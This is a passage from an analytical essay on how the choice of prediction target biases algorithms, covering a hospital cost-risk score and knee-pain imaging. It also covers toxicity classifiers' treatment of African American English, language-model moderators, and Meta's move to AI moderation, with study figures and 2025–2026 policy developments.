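The score's designers had left race out of its inputs. Autor's (2025) lecture slides for economics students, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, reproduce part of the study and present the result as a puzzle, because patients with identical medical histories get identical scores whatever their race, and the score predicts costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

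The explanation is that the algorithm was trained to predict medical spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients'.

For example, suppose two patients each have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. The first sees several specialists, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The second cannot easily get time off work and skips most specialist appointments, so his care costs $10,200. If patients qualify for extra help at a predicted cost of $11,000, a model that predicts cost accurately will select her but not him. If each further illness adds $2,000 to a patient's costs, he would need one more illness than she has to score at least as high. A model that predicts the number of active illnesses would rank them equally.

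The model's prediction of the second patient's spending is accurate. His costs are low partly because he did not get care he needed, and his resulting low score then counts against offering him more. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for such gaps in care, including transport, childcare, discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower spending than white patients on specialists and planned hospital surgery, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

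To estimate how the disparity affected who gets help, the researchers simulated a selection without it. They replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The retrained models give a more realistic idea than this figure of how much a better score could change. The simulation behind the figure used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real score can only predict. It also only replaced white patients with Black ones, so a very sick white patient below the cut-off stayed there.

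### Changing only the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's patients, again leaving out race. One predicted total costs, one avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one how many chronic illnesses would flare up. They then looked at the patients above the 97th percentile of each model's scores, including only patients whose records had not been used in training.

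| Target | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Its share of avoidable costs | Its share of active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illnesses instead of total costs would move 126 of every 1,000 places from white to Black patients. The patients, inputs and training method were the same, so the choice of target caused the difference. This evidence is unusually clear because in most disputes about biased systems, the data, model and target all differ at once.

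The health-cost case is weaker evidence that somebody chose the target to gain an advantage. The extra care saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the avoidable-cost model was better at finding patients heading for one, so an insurer that cared only about money would have had a reason to prefer it. That model also selected about 50% more Black patients than the total-cost model. Total cost was attractive because it was convenient. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that it is in many datasets and "you don't need to do any cleaning". Insurers record every bill because they have to pay it, but nobody has the same reason to record how ill a person is.

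Predicting spending more accurately would not have helped, because even a perfect prediction would put the second patient in the example behind the first. This is consistent with the power explanation, but also with an honest mistake about what to predict. The whole industry was making the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used scores, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

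The manufacturer's response also suggests that the problem was a mistake. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They continued to work with the company without pay, an arrangement of the kind Mühlhoff criticises as a free service to industry. But the company had apparently not found the problem itself, although it had the data to do so, and the patients who lost places had no way of noticing it.

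Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have corrected the score, but their decisions did little to change the effect of the target. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%. Doctors' choices were limited, though, because enrolment also depended on things like where a patient's practice was.

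### Training on patients' own reports of pain

The second study began by asking why Black Americans with knee arthritis report more pain than white Americans whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain might come from stress or other things outside the knee, or from damage that the radiologist's grade leaves out. The answer affects treatment, because surgery can help with damage inside the knee but not with stress.

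In 2021, the computer scientist Emma Pierson and colleagues, including Obermeyer, tested this with a neural network that predicted pain from X-rays. They used 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients who had arthritis or were at high risk of it. Radiologists had graded the X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades earlier in white British populations. The patients had answered questions about how much each knee hurt during everyday activities, scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain.

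The network's main target was the patient's pain score. For each X-ray, training tried to minimise

(*Y* − *Ŷ*)² + λ Σ (*C* − *Ĉ*)²

where *Y* is the reported pain score, *Ŷ* is the network's prediction of it, and the sum covers 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Each *C* is one of those features, *Ĉ* is the prediction of it, and λ sets how much the features count. Radiologists' judgements therefore helped to train the network, but the researchers picked its settings by how well it predicted pain.

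They tested it on 1,295 patients they had kept out of the training. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients', almost all of whom were white. When the researchers compared patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained about 9% of it. When they compared patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network explained 43%. They also compared patients by income and education:

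| Pain gap between | No adjustment | Same radiologist's grade | Same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9.7 points (9% explained) | 6.1 points (43% explained) |
| Lower- and higher-income patients | 4.2 points | 3.5 points (16%) | 2.9 points (32%) |
| Patients without and with a degree | 5.3 points | 4.9 points (8%) | 3.7 points (30%) |

The 43% is an estimate, with a plausible range from 33% to 56%. What the network found in the X-rays probably explains less than half of the racial gap, so causes outside the knee could account for much of the rest.

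The choice between the radiologist's grade and the network's score could affect who is eligible for surgery. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that makes a knee potentially eligible for replacement if the patient has severe pain and the X-ray shows severe arthritis. Among Black patients' knees, 11% qualified under the radiologist's grade and 22% under the network's score, with the same number of knees classed as severe overall.

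### What the network found

The knee study tests the effect of the target less exactly than the cost study does, because it mainly compares a network with a grade that people assigned. But the researchers also trained the same type of network to predict the grade. Its output closely matched the radiologists' grades (an R² of 0.87, where 1 is perfect), so it would presumably explain about as little of the racial gap as the grade does.

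The makeup of the training data mattered as well as the target. When Pierson and colleagues removed all the Black patients from the training data, the network reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups reduced it 4.9 times as much on average. The better target therefore helped even when the training data included no Black patients, but including them helped much more.

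This study also offers some support for the agency view. The radiologists' 19 features together accounted for only 73% of the variation in the network's score, so the score was not just those features with new weights. The network used something in the images that the people who designed the grade had missed. An account of AI that considers only who chose the target cannot explain this, because the researchers who chose pain did not know what in the X-ray would predict it. The result also counts somewhat against Jaeger's claim that an algorithm cannot go beyond the categories it came with. But the evidence concerns only representation, since the network pursued no goal when it scored a knee.

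Pierson and colleagues checked in several ways whether the network relied on a shortcut, as the chest X-ray models did. The score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, income and education, so it was not simply a proxy for those traits. The researchers also trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. The network still explained an average of 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. Covering parts of the image showed that the score depended mostly on the knee joint.

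These checks make a shortcut unlikely, but they do not identify which feature causes the pain. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that the researchers assumed a cause inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. The objection is partly fair, because a lifetime of heavy work could leave a mark on the bone, which the network would detect, and also cause pain somewhere else. Controlled trials of treatment, or a closer study of the joints that the network rated worse than radiologists did, could show whether what the network detects causes the pain or only occurs alongside it.

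Grote and Keeling also consider the possibility, which they call speculative, that the network is more accurate for Black patients than for white ones. They argue that doctors could still use it, because fairness should apply to the diagnosis a patient finally gets, not to the model's score alone. The cost study is some reason for caution here, since the final decisions in it kept most of the score's bias.

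### The new targets are proxies too

Neither new target measures exactly what people care about. Medical records include only the illnesses that doctors have diagnosed, so they omit some illnesses in people who struggle to see a doctor. This gap probably strengthens the case against the cost score. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the true difference in health at equal scores is larger than Obermeyer and colleagues measured, and a score trained on recorded illness would still rank some Black patients too low.

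A count of illnesses also gives a mild thyroid problem the same weight as heart failure. More fundamentally, extra care does not always help the sickest patients most. Health systems assume that patients who need more care also benefit more from it, and the retrained scores were based on the same assumption.

Reported pain depends on how people interpret the questions and what they are used to. It is also hard to predict from an X-ray. The network accounted for only 16% of the variation in patients' pain, and the grade for 10%. Pain does have one advantage as a target, which is that the network had to match patients' accounts of their own knees instead of a stranger's grade. The patients did not choose the target, however.

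Both studies measured who would get priority, but neither showed that those people would recover better. Pierson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not assess how using the network's score would affect patients. They also called their analysis of surgery speculative because their data did not show how doctors decide whether to operate. A trial like the Swedish one in breast screening could test whether the choice of target affects recovery. Researchers would assign clinics to select patients with one target or the other, then count hospital stays or measure pain a year later.

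### Scores and rules in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now have better ways to catch a bad target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the choice between costs and illnesses as the target, using a tool called AEquity that is designed to detect targets that distort the outcomes of one group. The tool could identify the less biased target from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, so a developer could run the check before building the full model.

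*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional evaluation would have missed the problem and approved the cost score, because costs are well measured and the score predicted them well.

Cost targets remain important in American health care. Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide publicly funded cover, costs more than $450 billion a year, and an algorithm adjusts the payments to each plan for its members' expected costs. If past spending on a group was too low, payments based on it can be too low. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) proposes two remedies. One fits the model to a fairer spending level for minority groups, and the other adjusts the model's predictions afterwards. Stanford HAI reports that both reached the fairer levels without sacrificing predictive performance in tests on data from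 more than 4.3 million people.

Optum now describes a product, Value Connect, that uses AI to identify who needs support and where action will have the greatest impact. Its stated aims are to improve members' health and reduce the total cost of care. Those aims can conflict, as they did for the two patients in the example, so someone still has to decide how to weigh illness against cost.

The main federal rule on such tools dates from 2024 and implements the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act. It covers tools for predicting risk and allocating resources, including insurers' algorithms, according to Fierce Healthcare. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that the rule excludes billing and administrative tools. A federal court has since struck down parts of the rule, but IFEBP's *HHS Vacates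 Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) describes those parts as concerning gender identity.

The rule's wording fits the cost score badly. In the text that CustomsMobile (2024) reproduces, health organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or certain other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Race would not have triggered this duty for the cost score, which did not use it as an input, but would have for a score that used race to help Black patients. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes such a score, built on family history records that were less complete for Black participants. Adding race to the model raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4% and made the model's risk estimates more accurate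 for Black participants.

A broader legal route has since narrowed. *Disparate impact* means that a practice harms one group more than another, even if unintentionally. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule that ends the US health department's use of this test under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The cost score is almost a textbook case of disparate impact, since its inputs excluded race and its makers followed normal industry practice. Intent would be very hard to prove. The change's effect on the 2024 rule, which rests on a separate law, is less clear.

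Hospitals may also get less information about the scores they buy. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ASTP/ONC, 2025), a December 2025 proposal from the federal health-technology office, would loosen the certification rules for health software, in part by removing the requirement for AI "model cards". The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these cards to nutrition labels. A hospital that does not know the target of a score could check the score's predictions against next year's bills, find them accurate for every group, and miss the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

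## Toxicity classifiers and African American English

A toxicity classifier predicts whether people would call a comment toxic. No laboratory test exists for that, whereas researchers could check the effects of a health-cost score against patients' blood tests. The best-known failure of these classifiers concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. It is common among African Americans, though many use it only sometimes or not at all.

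The standard toxicity classifier has been Perspective, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

### How a comment gets its score

Engineers make a classifier of this kind, and platforms use it, in five steps:

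1. Engineers gather comments. One public dataset from Jigsaw has about 2 million from Civil Comments, a platform that closed in 2017.
2. Raters read each comment, usually without knowing who wrote it, and mark whether it is toxic.
3. The engineers train a model to predict the raters' verdicts from the text.
4. The model gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1.
5. Staff at a platform choose a threshold and decide what happens to comments above it.

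It is less clear what the score measures. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that its instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. They also cite an experiment in which people spent less time on a social media platform after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. So a comment that raters call toxic may keep readers on the platform. The score is closer to a prediction of whether Jigsaw's raters would object to the comment.

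The score also can't be read as the probability that a comment on a given forum is toxic, because Jigsaw scaled the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 90% of the comments scoring 0.9 in that collection were toxic by the raters' standard. On a forum where only 3% of comments are toxic, only about 22% of the comments with that score would be toxic.

Perspective also receives only the text. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores for phrases with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%. An AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", scored 95%, although speakers of the dialect do not hear it as an insult.

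### What two studies found in 2019

Sap and colleagues investigated whether such errors came from the raters' labels. Twitter accounts rarely state the author's race, so they first had to estimate which tweets were in AAE. They used a model that other researchers had built by combining 60 million tweets from known locations with census data on who lived there. The model uses a tweet's words to estimate the probability that it is in AAE or in "white-aligned" English.

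They then examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers had labelled. In both, tweets that looked more like AAE were more likely to have a label of "offensive" or "abusive". Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it wrongly applied these labels to tweets it had not seen:

| Training collection | Label | AAE tweets wrongly given the label | White-aligned tweets wrongly given the label |
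|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

"Wrongly" here means contrary to the crowdworkers' labels. They had already labeled AAE tweets offensive unusually often, and the first classifier then gave that label to nearly half of those they had not. (A few of those may have been labeled hate speech instead.) The way the tweets were collected probably explains part of this. The dataset's makers searched Twitter for terms from a list of hate-speech vocabulary, and the crowdworkers labeled 77% of the results offensive, so the classifier had few inoffensive tweets to learn from.

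The pattern also appeared in other tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The researchers also tested tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, so they didn't have to infer race from the wording. The average probability was 20.0% for tweets by African American users and 13.5% for tweets by white users.

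In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five datasets. The classifier trained on a dataset that Davidson and Weber had helped build showed the widest racial gap. It labelled 17.3% of tweets in language associated with Black users as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets in language associated with white users.

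Such gaps might reflect more abuse in one set of tweets rather than errors by the classifiers, so Davidson and colleagues also compared tweets that shared a particular word. Among tweets with the variant of the n-word that ends in "a", most gaps shrank, and two classifiers labelled the white-aligned tweets as hate speech more often. The classifier trained on Davidson's own collection labelled 64.5% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 57.8% of the Black-aligned ones. Among tweets containing "bitch", however, another classifier labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Vocabulary explains part of the difference, but the researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out real differences in abuse unless people checked the tweets.

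Sap and colleagues' last experiment avoids this problem because it held the tweets constant and changed only what raters knew. They gave 1,351 tweets to separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the text, one also saw the likely dialect, and one received a prompt to think about the author's likely race. For the AAE tweets, the share of "yes" answers was:

| What raters knew | Offensive to you? | Could offend anyone? |
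|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Text and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Text and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the drops except the one from 26.9% to 23.2% were too large to attribute to chance. This is good evidence that the missing context affected the labels. It doesn't show which labels were right, since some raters may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the raters were white.

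### One threshold and two error rates

Applying the same threshold to every tweet cannot remove a difference in scores between dialects. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an open model trained on Jigsaw's data, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard American English, and more AAE tweets exceeded the threshold at every setting except the extremes. Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless, which can't be quite true, so the results measure the gap in scores better than the rate of wrongful removal.

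A hypothetical example shows how much a platform can do about such a gap. Two groups of users, one writing in AAE and the other not, each post 1,000 harmless comments and 100 abusive ones. The model scores the two groups' abusive comments alike but gives higher scores to the AAE group's harmless comments.

| Threshold | Harmless AAE comments removed | Other harmless comments removed | Abusive comments removed in each group |
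|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 180 | 40 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 10 | 40 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the platform is three times as likely to remove a harmless comment if it is in AAE. Raising the threshold to 0.9 prevents many of these removals in both groups, but the ratio rises to eight to one. The platform could call this progress because the gap between the groups fell from 200 comments to 70, while a critic could say the disparity got worse because the ratio rose.

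The platform could also use a threshold of 0.9 for AAE and 0.5 for everything else. Wrongful removals would then be nearly equal, at 80 and 100. But it would remove only 40 of the 100 abusive comments in AAE instead of 90, and the targets of those comments may well speak AAE too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) makes the same point about dialects in general. Only a model that better distinguishes harmless from abusive AAE could reduce one error without increasing the other.

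### Whose label is the right one

Many proposals for a better model start with the raters. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs. Choosing raters more carefully has not always worked. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues studied, but the classifier trained on it still marked Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones. According to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), telling raters about dialect can also backfire by reinforcing their prejudices.

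*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that even with perfect labels, a model could learn and exaggerate a false link between AAE and abuse. It proposes training the classifier to detect abuse while suppressing the features that reveal the dialect.

These remedies assume that a comment has a correct label. Yang (2024) makes the same assumption in *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification*, which treats a second round of hand labelling as correct and, on that basis, suggests that a classifier made fewer mistakes than the people whose labels had trained it.

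Another approach is to model each community's judgments separately. Davidson and colleagues reject a single standard for everyone because a model that suits one community may discriminate against another. They also acknowledge the difficulty of deciding what a platform should do when a white user applies a reclaimed word to a Black user. The two users' communities might judge it differently. The platform would also have to know or guess who both users are, which means holding sensitive data about people who already face more abuse than most.

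A more radical position is that "offensive" has no single true label. Hartmann and colleagues want scores to show how far people agree, and developers to preserve disagreements between groups instead of averaging them. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a thesis on evaluating generative AI, argues more generally that evaluations should report a spread of answers, and that measures help create what they seem only to record. Perspective illustrates the second claim. AI developers used it to filter toxic text out of training data and researchers then used it to grade the resulting models, so in much of this work "toxic" came to mean whatever Perspective scored above a threshold.

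Reporting the spread of ratings is useful, but someone at the platform must still decide whose judgment counts. If 70% of all raters but only 20% of AAE speakers call a comment toxic, the comment must either stay up or come down.

I think each side is right about different comments. A rater who takes "I saw his ass yesterday" for an insult has misunderstood it, and a speaker of the dialect can correct the mistake. Two raters who both understand a joke may still disagree about whether it is offensive, and better training won't settle that.

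A disputed toxicity label can be checked only against more people's opinions, whereas a biopsy can show whether a shadow that radiologists disagree about is cancerous. Some related facts can be checked, such as whether the person addressed felt threatened or whether readers left the discussion. A platform could train a model to predict one of those, but it would be changing the target, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced costs with illnesses, and it would have to justify the new target.

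The case partly supports the power explanation, but not its claim about motive. Different or better-informed raters would have produced different labels, and most AAE speakers had no say in who rated their posts. But nobody obviously gained from removing harmless tweets. Jigsaw itself published the finding that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man" and later ran a public competition on such errors, which suggests it was not indifferent to them.

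### Language models as moderators

Many platforms are now replacing classifiers with language models that apply a written policy to each post. These models could have inherited some of the classifiers' errors. Google and DeepMind reported filtering training text with Perspective, which would have removed a disproportionate share of AAE. Developers also train language models with *reward models*, which score possible answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often scored African American Language lower than mainstream English and matched human preferences on it less well, by about four percentage points on average.

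*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used a cleaner design than the tweet studies. It gave 19 language models pairs of texts with identical content, one in standard English and one with AAE features such as "ain't" or a missing "is", so content cannot explain a difference between the two answers. Toxicity was one of 16 judgments the models made, and the general finding was that their annotations reproduced racial stereotypes.

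The most direct recent test of moderation concerns reclaimed slurs, which are only a small part of AAE. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The paper compared these judgments with those of four general language models and four moderation systems, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs, and for the n-word it was negative for nearly every system. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its makers had designed it to check chatbot conversations rather than social media posts.

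The community raters had assumed that the author belonged to the group, so a model that did not assume this could disagree with them without misreading the post. Two other studies suggest that this assumption matters a great deal. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* gave models a hate-speech policy and simulated posts that varied the slur and the user's demographics. The larger models' decisions were close to those of 1,854 human participants, although biases remained. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* found that GPT-4o recognised norms about reclaimed slurs much as people did. Yet GPT-4o was among the models that did poorly in Chance and Chang's test, where it had only the text.

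A capable model can therefore use information about the speaker when it has any, unlike a classifier that receives only text. But it may use that information badly, and agreement with human participants in general does not show agreement with AAE speakers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the open models in Chance and Chang's test were small, so none of these results is a good guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

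Moderation results also depend on the supplier. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes a comparison using 1.3 million sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral service treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five specialised commercial services and found that they flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech but missed hate that used no obvious slur. The same people could therefore have harmless posts removed while abuse aimed at them stays up.

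One clear advantage of language models is that a platform can change the policy they apply without retraining them. Changing the policy is a version of the moved-water test, and it had uneven results in Chance and Chang's study. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use brought some models closer to the community's judgment but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most after the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language was allowed. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Most of this improvement came from the model becoming more lenient overall, as if its threshold had been raised, rather than from getting better at telling the two uses apart.

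Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Jigsaw's labels will remain in use because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on its datasets. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying it, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the raters' guidelines. Outsiders can measure how much more often Perspective flagged AAE, but without more documentation they cannot tell whether the cause was who the raters were, what Jigsaw told them or which comments they saw.

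## Meta's transfer of moderation to language models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is moving moderation work from its older classifiers and human reviewers to language models. It had rewritten its rules on speech about a year earlier, so the case involves changes to both the moderation system and its objective.

Meta's new rules on hateful conduct, which date from January 7, 2025, allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation but kept the bans on Holocaust denial and various slurs (Fortune, 2025). Meta also deleted a sentence explaining that it banned hate speech because such speech creates intimidation and exclusion and sometimes promotes violence. For less serious violations, Meta began to rely more on users' reports and less on its own searches.

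On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would bring in more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. According to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had taken over half of all requests for human review by June, and would handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

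The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the 50% figure to 2025. Meta's own documents fit 2026 better, because in December 2025 the company said it was still testing its newest models. But Meta had been using language models since early 2025 to remove posts from reviewers' queues when it was confident the posts broke no rules, and the 50% may include some of that work.

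### A policy, past decisions and a test

Meta's experts write the policy. Engineers train the models on past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a model's verdicts with those of its most experienced reviewers before the model makes real decisions.

Outsiders would struggle to repeat this test. The Independent pointed out in 2025 that the published policy only summarises the rules moderators apply, which are far more detailed and usually secret. Meta has also changed the model, telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

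Meta's main claim is that its latest systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more actual violations. If human reviewers removed 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly, then on the simplest reading of Meta's figures the models would remove 990 posts that broke the rules and 87 that did not. The share of correct removals would rise from 90% to about 92%. If the test was fair, that is a modest improvement for both the targets of abuse and the people whose harmless posts would have been wrongly removed.

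But an average can improve while results get worse for some users. Suppose 90 of the reviewers' 100 mistakes were in English and 10 in Swahili. If the models made 67 mistakes in English and 20 in Swahili, the total would fall by 13% even though mistakes in Swahili had doubled.

Meta employees described something like this to the Guardian, which published their accounts on November 25, 2026. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports their claims that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often take down posts that should stay up. Some teams had lost half their staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Meta replied with its 13% and 10% figures and said that users can appeal. It also said that any claim that it enforces its rules according to people's politics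 or advocacy is baseless.

Both accounts could be accurate. The employees saw particular failures but gave no rates, and people who are losing colleagues to a new system may be quicker to notice its faults. Meta has rates, but Infobae found no description of how it ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included (*Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error*, 2026). Results for each language would do much to settle the matter. In March, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, had urged the company to publish similar results, showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

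Meta's early tests also suggest that the gains are uneven. Meta reported that the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the 60% figure is comparable with the 13% average, the systems must do worse than average on some other kinds of content. Meta also reported early success with fraud. Unlike with toxicity, an investigator can often check the answer, for example by comparing a fake shop's web address with the real one.

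Even a full set of results would only measure how often the models agree with Meta. Meta's *Precision* (2025) counts a removal as correct if the people who label Meta's samples judge that the post broke its policies. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. If Meta's tests use the same standard, "13% fewer mistakes" means that the models match the company's reading of its own rules more often than its human reviewers do. That benefits users, because people who follow the rules should keep their posts. But the figure doesn't show whether the rules are fair or prevent harm. For example, Meta changed its rules in January 2025, so removing a post that called gay people mentally ill would have counted as correct on January 6 and as a mistake two days later.

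### What happened after the rules changed

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that the company removed millions of posts a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong, excluding action against large spam attacks. Meta then turned off some automated systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review. By Meta's count, mistakes in the United States halved by the end of March. The weekly number was down by more than 75% by August, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

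Some of the fall in mistakes could have come from removing less content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter, its lowest figure since 2018, and that Meta had not explained how it calculated that mistakes had halved. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them by mistake, and later removes 500 with the same accuracy, its mistakes fall to 75 without any improvement in judgement.

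Precision, the share of removals that were correct, avoids this problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, which were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of removals that are wrong has therefore gone from one or two in ten to about one in ten or slightly less. That is an improvement, but much less dramatic than 75%. (The comparison is rough, because the 75% covers only the United States.)

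Precision takes no account of abuse that stays up. For that, Meta estimates *prevalence*, which is how often rule-breaking content appears on its platforms. It has described prevalence as steady in most categories, but its figure for violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled in a year and a half:

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
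| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More people shared such posts, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Meta also attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Any threshold involves this trade-off, and the company acknowledged it here. The third-quarter jump is harder to interpret. If retraining the people who label the samples can move the figure that much, the table can't show how much more violence users actually saw.

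In March, Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would change its measuring method again, using AI to help estimate prevalence in its next reports. In the next report, it credited language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of content views to 0.07–0.08%. If similar models both remove posts and estimate what is left, any kind of image they fail to recognise will be missing from both the removal count and the prevalence estimate.

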